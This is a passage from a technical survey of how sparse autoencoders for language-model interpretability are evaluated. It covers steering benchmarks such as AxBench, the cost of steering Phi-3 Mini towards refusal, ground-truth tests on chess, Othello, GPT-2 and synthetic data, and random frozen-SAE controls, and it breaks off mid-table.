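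SAEs might also help to inspect models after unlearning by other methods. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It ranks latents by how much more strongly they activate on cybersecurity texts than on ordinary ones. If the top-ranked latents still fired after unlearning, the model would probably still have the knowledge. If they didn't fire, the result would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning can change how a model encodes a subject, and an SAE trained on the original model might no longer detect it.

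## Steering a model's output

Steering means changing what a language model writes by altering its activations as it runs. Researchers who clamp latents to remove knowledge are steering away from a subject. More often, the aim is to push the text towards a concept. To do this with latent $j$, a researcher adds its decoder direction $d_j$ to the residual stream at each token:

$$x' = x + s\,m_j\,d_j$$

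Here $m_j$ is the highest value recorded for the latent, and $s$ is the steering factor. If $m_j$ is 50 and $s$ is 0.8, the edit adds 40 units of the latent's direction. Clamping the latent to 40 would add less if it was already active.

Strong interventions can make a model repeat itself, so any score for steering has to measure both the intended effect and the damage to the model's output. In an early test on GPT-2 XL, Conmy and Nanda plotted the share of completions containing words for the target concept against the model's loss on ordinary text. A single latent for anger gave a better trade-off than an existing steering vector made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". For weddings, however, the latents they hand-picked as interpretable did notably worse than the existing vector.

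### Input latents and output latents

A latent that responds to a concept may not make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input latents, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which mainly promote certain words. To tell the two apart, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into predictions. This gives the 20 tokens the direction would promote most if it went straight to the output.

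The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20. The output score measures what happens when the latent is amplified. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," with a steering factor of 10, and find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is approximately:

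$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top. The output score then almost equals the token's probability.

A latent at layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With a suitable steering factor, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

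In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores typically appeared in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. This fits the finding by Paulo and colleagues that a latent can clearly affect the output even when it is hard to say what makes it fire.

### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of SAEs with other steering methods. It covers the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four layers, the researchers sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept is the label of some latent in the SAE under test.

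For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote training examples in which the response to an ordinary instruction includes the concept. Responses that the Gemma model wrote without steering brought the total to 144 examples per concept.

The detection task is to decide whether a text contains the concept. Its test set includes deliberately difficult negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, a negative might mention a bank that lends money.

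In the steering task, the model answers 10 instructions per concept while a method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues try 14 steering factors, choose the best on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present ($c$), whether the response relates to the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

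$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose the concept is weddings and the instruction is to explain how vaccines work. A clear explanation that never mentions weddings is rated 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance to the instruction and 2 for fluency. The ordinary mean would be 1.33, but the AxBench score is 0. If the explanation includes a clumsy reference to a wedding, the ratings are 1, 2 and 2, and the score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A response that only repeats the word "wedding" scores 0 because it is neither fluent nor relevant.

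### What AxBench found

The table shows averages over the four sites. Detection scores are AUCs, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept (for detection, it judges the text) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
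| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Uses the latent whose label is the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
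| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored about 0.71 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, while SAEs scored about 0.165 on both, so the gap was wider on the larger model. A method would average 0.165 if about one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

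In the two SAE rows, choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE therefore usually contained a good detector, but it often wasn't the latent with the matching label. However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection task may not require much understanding of the concept. Choosing the latent with labelled examples had no effect on steering, which suggests that steering has a different problem. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so good detection is a poor guide to steering for supervised methods too.

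Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs scored low partly because of the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract concepts. They also found that clamping a latent averaged 0.088, worse than adding its direction, so the choice of edit does not explain the low scores.

### Selecting latents by their effect

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. They repeated its steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with a high output score. The baselines in this table are the figures Wu and colleagues published.

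| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents improves steering two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with older published scores. Compared with their own rerun, selection raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Prompting, LoReFT and LoRA still scored higher at both layers, as did ReFT-r1 at layer 20.

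The comparison with the baselines is also uneven. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge and sampled their own instructions. They also averaged each rating over the five test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues scored each response separately. If one response is rated 0, 2 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another is rated 2, 2 and 0, both score 0 under Wu and colleagues' method. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first cannot lower the result, so it may account for some of the rise that appeared before any selection.

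Selection also limits the SAE score to concepts whose latents pass the filter, while the baselines had to steer towards all 500. In a separate test on randomly chosen latents, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them. Someone who wants to steer towards an excluded concept would need another latent or another method.

The output score is still useful because it requires only one forward pass per latent and no labelled data. In tests on short completions, raising the score threshold to 0.9 about doubled how often the model produced the latent's promoted tokens, while removing latents at random did not. These tests somewhat favour the output score, since both measure the same tokens.

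Later work looks for other ways to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice, and that adding related latents produced by feature splitting can help. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the arrangement of decoder directions partly predicts how strongly a latent needs amplifying. On Qwen3-8B, the arrangement predicted only whether a latent could steer at all, and the signal weakened in deep layers.

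### AxBench results in 2026

The strongest case for SAEs on AxBench in 2026 comes from giving their latents better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled Gemma Scope latents with the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They matched a latent to a tag if the latent fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others, removed latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They then clamped each latent at its own strength, chosen from 20 options.

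On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as Wu and colleagues' published LoRA baseline. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the original low ones, which suggests that labels and selection accounted for most of the difference. Leaving out the output score lowered performance only slightly. This is surprising given the work of Arad and colleagues, and it may mean that a latent with an accurate label often steers well without a separate test of its effect.

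In their paper's full title, they say that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but in the text they say that steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". Prompting also improved, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automated description. Like Arad and colleagues, they scored only concepts for which they had found a suitable latent. They also noticed that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to text that plainly matched the label, so some scores may be too low.

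Other methods have moved further ahead. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes activation steering that imitates the effect of a prompt, and reports the best results so far at layer 20 of both Gemma models, above prompting and several versions of LoRA. It does not present this as an SAE method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 from Wu and colleagues, so their fine-tuning baseline probably could have scored higher too. The prompting score has been more stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, close to the original 1.075.

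One SAE method scores above 1.08, but on a different task. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's three ratings to judge whether text matches one of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Its SAE method scores 1.399 on "Evaluate", against 1.389 for a similar method without an SAE, but less than 0.51 on "Remember". These scores are weak evidence of how well the method would steer towards AxBench's own concepts, and none of these results shows an SAE method matching prompting on those concepts.

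### What steering refusal costs

AxBench measures only part of the damage that steering does. Its judge rates whether a response is on the same topic as the instruction but not how informative it is, so a fluent answer with false facts can get full marks.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this damage more directly in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. The researchers, from EleutherAI and Microsoft, wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They found candidate latents by recording which ones fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then amplified the candidates one by one. Latent 22373 raised refusals most consistently, so they clamped it to 10 or 12 on every prompt and compared the results with those from a system prompt, a standing instruction to consider safety before answering.

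| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

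Steering stopped many harmful requests that got past the system prompt, but it also made the model much less capable. O'Brien and colleagues found that the model never refused a question on the ability tests, so it was attempting the questions and getting them wrong. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the drop in capability did not come from poor reconstruction.

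Amplifying a latent for philosophy, which is unrelated to refusal, could reduce accuracy even more than steering refusal did, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering refusal raised the share of harmful prompts refused from 59.8 to 80.0 percent but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 78.9 to 60.7 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a classifier flags a prompt, much like the conditional clamping that improved unlearning. Their results come from one small SAE on Phi-3 Mini and a brief check on Llama, so steering's side effects may differ with other SAEs and models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader set of tests for these side effects, using AxBench's 500 concepts and the same two Gemma models.

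### Whether losing to prompting makes SAEs useless

For someone who runs a chat model and wants it to mention a known subject, SAEs have no practical value for control. Prompting takes fewer resources than steering with a latent, works better on AxBench, and had little effect on general ability in the refusal experiment.

The conclusion is weaker where prompting is unavailable or the model does not follow the prompt. A user can write a jailbreak that overrides a system prompt, but cannot undo an edit to the activations by typing. The refusal results partly support this argument, since the latent did much better than the system prompt on single harmful requests but slightly worse on attacks spread over several turns. Jørgensen and Hansen add that chat models are trained to follow prompts, which makes prompting unusually hard to beat. A base model without that training might respond less well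 to prompting.

However, cases where prompting is impossible favour steering in general, and SAEs are only one way to get a steering direction. ReFT-r1 also works on activations, and it beat the SAEs at all four AxBench sites in the original comparison. Wu and colleagues put its cost at less than one cent per concept for 144 generated examples.

Like the probing studies, AxBench gives every method the concept in advance, so it does not test whether SAEs help to find unknown concepts. Even if an SAE is essential for finding a concept, a person who has read the latent's description can put the same words in a prompt or use them to generate training examples for ReFT-r1, and either method may steer towards the concept better than the SAE does.

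Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in production, but they regard it as a causal test of a latent's label. Steering does not need to beat prompting to be useful for this. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the texts used to choose it. A failure is harder to interpret. For example, the latent for "primary" had an accurate label but could not steer the output, because its role was to detect the word in the input.

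## Tests in which the true features are known

Nobody could check the scores described so far against a list of the features the language model really uses. Researchers can get such a list, or something close to one, in less realistic settings. They can study a model trained on a board game, where the rules define what there is to represent; use labelled prompts to work out the features of one small task that GPT-2 performs; or generate artificial activations from features they chose themselves. But an SAE may behave differently on the activations of an ordinary language model doing ordinary work.

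### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time, and linear probes can recover the position of the pieces from both models' activations almost perfectly, so the information is there for an SAE to find.

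The basic features are facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. For chess, the researchers also listed strategic properties, such as a fork or a pin. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage measures how well single latents match the properties. A latent counts as "on" when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each property $g$ in the list $G$, the researchers take the latent with the highest F1 score, then average over the list:

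$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\text{latent } i;\, g)$$

Board reconstruction allows several latents to represent the same property. For each piece and square, the researchers use 1,000 games to find every latent that, when active, correctly indicates that piece on that square at least 95 percent of the time. On 1,000 new games, they predict that the piece is there whenever any of those latents is active, then calculate the F1 score of the predicted board, ignoring empty squares.

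Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. One latent fires in 40 of them, when there is also a pawn on e4, and another fires in 40 others. Neither gives false alarms. The better single latent has an F1 of only 0.57, but together the two find the knight 80 times, for an F1 of 0.89. Many latents in the chess SAEs did respond to such combinations of pieces, which is why reconstruction scores were much higher than coverage:

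| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best results for each method. An appendix gives lower figures for chess SAEs, 0.41 and 0.67, so they may fall further below the probes than the table shows.

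Both scores clearly separate trained models from random ones, which automated interpretability often fails to do. Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces that have not moved, because these are easy to place from the move number alone. When they included them, an SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction instead of 0.01. Some of the strategic properties are also easy to detect from the list of moves. An SAE on the random model scored 0.75 on whether a player may still castle, because castling has its own notation. Knowing the true features is therefore not enough for a good test if an SAE can detect them from the surface of the text.

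The strategic properties also show why researchers can't assume that a model has a feature for every concept they list. The best SAE's coverage was 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins, but linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67. The chess model may not represent these concepts as directions, in which case the low coverage is not a failure of the SAE.

SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes did not differ in loss recovered or L0. But the scores cover only what the researchers thought to list, and tracking 64 squares is a much simpler task than modeling text from the internet.

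### Names in GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) worked with a real language model but only one task. Given "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Anna". Earlier research had traced this behavior to a circuit of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others then copy the other name to the output. Three attributes describe each prompt: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

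From these labels, the researchers built a supervised dictionary, which has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for value $v$ of attribute $a$ is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{a=v} = \bar{x}_{a=v} - \bar{x}$$

If the average activation is (2, 1) over all prompts and (5, 1) over prompts with Mary as the recipient, the vector for "recipient is Mary" is the difference, (3, 0). If the vector for "recipient is Anna" is (0, 2), one can change Mary to Anna in the activation (5.5, 1.2) by subtracting (3, 0) and adding (0, 2), which gives (2.5, 3.2).

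These dictionaries only approximate the true features, so the researchers first checked that the dictionaries worked. They replaced activations in the circuit with the sum of the overall average and three vectors, and GPT-2 still performed the task well. More than 80 percent of the time, swapping one vector for another gave the same next token as replacing the whole activation.

Makelov and colleagues then compared SAEs with this standard. They used a greedy search to find the few latents whose removal or addition brought an activation closest to that of a prompt with a different name or order. The search could pick different latents for every prompt, regardless of their meaning, so the latents did not have to match the researchers' three attributes.

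Editing latents in SAEs trained only on prompts for this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but it took more edits than with the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on general web text, it often took edits to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random during training. Yet many latents in the web-text SAEs had clear meanings, such as a particular recipient's name. As with steering, latents that are easy to interpret may work poorly for changing the output.

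The SAEs were weak, however. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them thoroughly, and most of those trained on web text recovered only 40 to 90 percent of the loss, even when measured against average activations instead of zeros. Their more lasting result is a fault they call feature occlusion. In one attention head, the recipient's name and the giver's name both affected the answer, but SAEs learned many latents for recipients and few for givers. The vectors for recipients were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for givers. A small difference in size can therefore hide a feature that the model uses, and only someone who already knew about the feature would notice its absence.

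Building a supervised dictionary this way requires an already mapped circuit. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates the mapping. It changes one attribute of a prompt, uses gradients to estimate which connections between attention heads affect the answer most, and builds the supervised vectors at those points. Instead of training a separate SAE for each head, it takes the latents active in a residual stream SAE, keeps those that align well with the head's output, and recalculates their values to fit that output. The test therefore takes little compute, but it evaluates the SAE's decoder directions more than its encoder because it discards the encoder's values.

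Venhoff and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B with a task that requires the model to continue a repeated pattern of names. The supervised dictionary made the intended change more than 80 percent of the time. For one group of connections, Gemma Scope SAEs succeeded 40 to 50 percent of the time with 16 edits. With two edits, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded about 25 percent of the time and the one with 16,000 about 5 percent. Wider SAEs did better, as they had on board games, even though they have more absorption. A latent for one name is useful in a task about names, and neither this task nor the chess task tests whether SAEs fully capture general concepts.

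### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

With artificial data, researchers know every feature exactly. Older experiments of this kind often used fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each activation comes from four steps:

1. They draw at random which features fire. The most common fires in 40 percent of activations and the rarest in 0.05 percent, and some tend to fire together.
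2. They silence any feature whose parent is silent. A feature for spaniels, for example, could fire only if the one for dogs did. These family trees contain 10,880 of the features, and features with the same parent never fire together.
3. They give each remaining feature a strength. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. They multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector.

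On average, 34 features are active at once. The feature directions overlap, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The SAEs deliberately have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because real SAEs are probably also too narrow for everything a language model represents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics card, so the researchers could train five copies of each SAE from different random starting points. The copies' scores barely differed.

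### Scoring directions and firing

Two scores compare an SAE with the known features. Chanin calls them GT-MCC and GT-F1, where GT stands for ground truth, in later work that uses this benchmark to check the scores in SAEBench.

GT-MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, concerns directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With $L$ latents, $N$ features, and all directions scaled to length 1, the score is the average over the pairs:

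$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

GT-F1 matches each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction, and several latents may share one feature. The score is the average F1 of the latents when their firing is used to detect whether their matched features are firing. Any value above zero counts as firing.

The earlier pig example, with slightly different numbers, shows how the two scores can disagree. The true direction for "mammal" is (1, 0), the one for "pig" is (0, 1), and a text about a pig has the activation (0.75, 1). The SAE has absorbed "mammal" into its pig latent, so its decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Only the second latent fires on pig texts, with the value 1.25. The cosine similarity between the true direction and the decoder direction is 1 for "mammal" and 0.8 for "pig", so the MCC is 0.90.

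If 5 of 100 texts about mammals are about pigs, the mammal latent fires on the other 95 and has an F1 of 0.97. The pig latent's F1 is 1, so the average is 0.99. If 50 of the 100 are about pigs, the mammal latent's F1 falls to 0.67 and the average to 0.83, while the MCC stays at 0.90. Absorption by a rare feature therefore barely lowers GT-F1, but the distorted direction lowers GT-MCC by the same amount in both cases.

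Neither scale gives the percentage of features found. Even a random direction has some near neighbour among 16,384 features, so an SAE that had learned nothing would still have an MCC of roughly 0.15.

### Familiar faults on artificial data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, a pattern also seen on most of SAEBench's evaluations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well, which also matches experience with language models. At a higher L0, latents detected more cases of their features but also fired more often when those features were absent, the same trade-off that appeared in the first-letter task.

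SAEs also did worse than ordinary probes on the artificial data, as they have in other tests. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974, with an AUC of 0.9999. The activations therefore contained information that a linear classifier could read but the SAEs failed to separate. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers used labelled data to choose the threshold that maximized each probe's F1, but counted an SAE latent as firing at any value above zero. A latent that often fires weakly by mistake would also score higher with a tuned threshold.

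The most informative result is that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which SAEBench's main comparison did not include, had the best reconstruction of the five designs but did poorly on MCC and F1. While other SAEs calculate all their latents' values at once, a Matching Pursuit SAE chooses one latent at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

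For example, suppose a single feature produces the activation (10, 0), and the SAE's latent for that feature points slightly off, along (0.96, 0.28). The latent's value is 9.6, which leaves a remainder of (0.78, −2.69) and a squared error of 7.84. A latent for an unrelated concept points along (0, −1). This direction is perpendicular to the original activation, so an encoder that compared each decoder direction with that activation would not activate the latent. But the direction fits the remainder well, so a Matching Pursuit SAE gives the latent a value of 2.69, which reduces the squared error to 0.61. The reconstruction improves because the SAE has activated a latent for a concept that was absent.

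More overlap between features should provide more such opportunities. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features constant and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, the other designs reconstructed less accurately, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more accurately but had lower MCC and F1. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, nobody could have distinguished this from progress. The researchers suggest that more flexible encoders may overfit in this way, which would help explain why simple ones are hard to beat, but Matching Pursuit is the only flexible encoder they tested.

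### When features are rare

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler synthetic experiment, in which SAEs did worse. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions. The features fired independently, about 20 at a time. The SAEs had a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 latents, so unlike those in SynthSAEBench they had room for every feature. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

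In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about 1 in 16 activations to about 1 in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

When the features varied in frequency, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, whether an SAE had found 43 percent of the features or 7 percent. How well an SAE reconstructs activations therefore does not measure how many of the true features it has recovered. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. This follows from the loss, because a feature that fires once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to the average error.

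More strangely, when the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. The methods differ only in that TopK applies its quota to each activation instead of a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think this stricter quota leaves training less room to settle on another way of dividing up the activations. They did not test this explanation further, but it fits results from the mathematics of sparse coding, where many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data about equally well unless strong conditions hold.

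### Does failure on artificial data predict failure on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs rest on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and the artificial data is built to satisfy it. A design that fails on this data should therefore be unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be only partly true. Decode Research makes the same argument in its *SynthSAEBench* documentation and presents the benchmark as a complement to SAEBench, not a replacement.

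When SAEs do badly on language models, their defenders can say that the concept was not a direction, or not a feature of the model at all. Artificial data rule out both explanations, especially when ordinary probes have detected the same features almost perfectly. SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench also share faults with SAEs trained on language models, which suggests that its data resemble real activations in some important ways. Korznikov and colleagues add that the features in their test were independent, and that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. SynthSAEBench modestly supports this claim, since stronger correlations slightly lowered F1, though their effect on MCC was mixed.

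Data made of perfectly linear features can still be harder to take apart than a real model's activations, for instance because the features are more crowded, so data that fits the assumption is not necessarily easier. By the formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give for random directions, the average feature in the Korznikov data has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the figure for SynthSAEBench. The Korznikov data also has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. A language model might also have learned to place features that often occur together at wide angles, which random directions do not imitate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or the right amount of overlap, correlation and hierarchy.

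These choices can determine which design ranks first. Matryoshka SAEs came first in SynthSAEBench, whose features form hierarchies of the kind that Matryoshka training is meant to handle. In the Korznikov data, which have no such hierarchies, they were among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features. A design could also fail an artificial test simply because nobody had adjusted its training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings used in SAEBench to suit their data, and gave Matryoshka SAEs a new loss term that reduced the number of inactive latents.

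The lower-bound claim is therefore more convincing for particular faults than for overall scores. Absorption and the invented concepts of Matching Pursuit result from incentives in training, and those incentives will exist in a language model wherever one concept implies another or directions overlap. A figure such as 7 percent depends on how crowded and how rare the test's designers made the features. It may not predict results on a trained network, since SAEs in the board-game tests recovered most of the position from one. But those SAEs had at least 4,096 latents for a few hundred facts about pieces, far more latents per fact than any SAE is likely to have on a large language model.

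## Random controls, noise and the power to rank autoencoders

Researchers can tell which of two SAEs has found more of the true features when the data is artificial, but not when it comes from a real language model. In that case, they can make an SAE that they know is worse by randomizing part of it, then check whether its scores fall. Korznikov and colleagues did this and left the language model intact, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model.

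### Frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of control SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values. The encoder still learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. After every training step, the researchers pull back any direction that has moved too far.
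- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random values, which fixes the pattern that each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The controls had the same training data and settings as ordinary SAEs. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
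|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that the controls nearly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The controls' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues don't say which control scored 0.87, but they report 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE.

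No single control came close on every score. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on editing, only slightly above the roughly 0.5 that an edit that changes nothing scores on RAVEL. The frozen encoder did badly on interpretability, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

The controls also had editing scores close to those of trained SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. But the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, barely better than doing nothing, so a control that did nothing would also have come close.

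Across both models and all the controls, trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons and significantly higher probing or editing scores in 41 of 60. With only three seeds per SAE, the other 19 comparisons are better described as inconclusive than as ties.

### How random the controls are

Of the random controls, the soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on both reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has less than a 1 in 10<sup>315</sup> chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random starting directions. They take this as evidence that the control scores well without learning meaningful directions.

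The calculation is about whether a latent can point almost straight at a feature. A latent can respect the limit and still learn a good deal. Let $r$ be its random starting direction and $f$ a feature direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can then move to:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the random direction and 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, so nearly all features are close to perpendicular to it. Training can therefore raise a latent's similarity to a feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6, which is roughly the similarity between the ordinary "starts with S" latent and its probe in the spelling experiments.

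Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. For each limit, the table also gives the highest cosine similarity possible with a perpendicular feature. The last row shows the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
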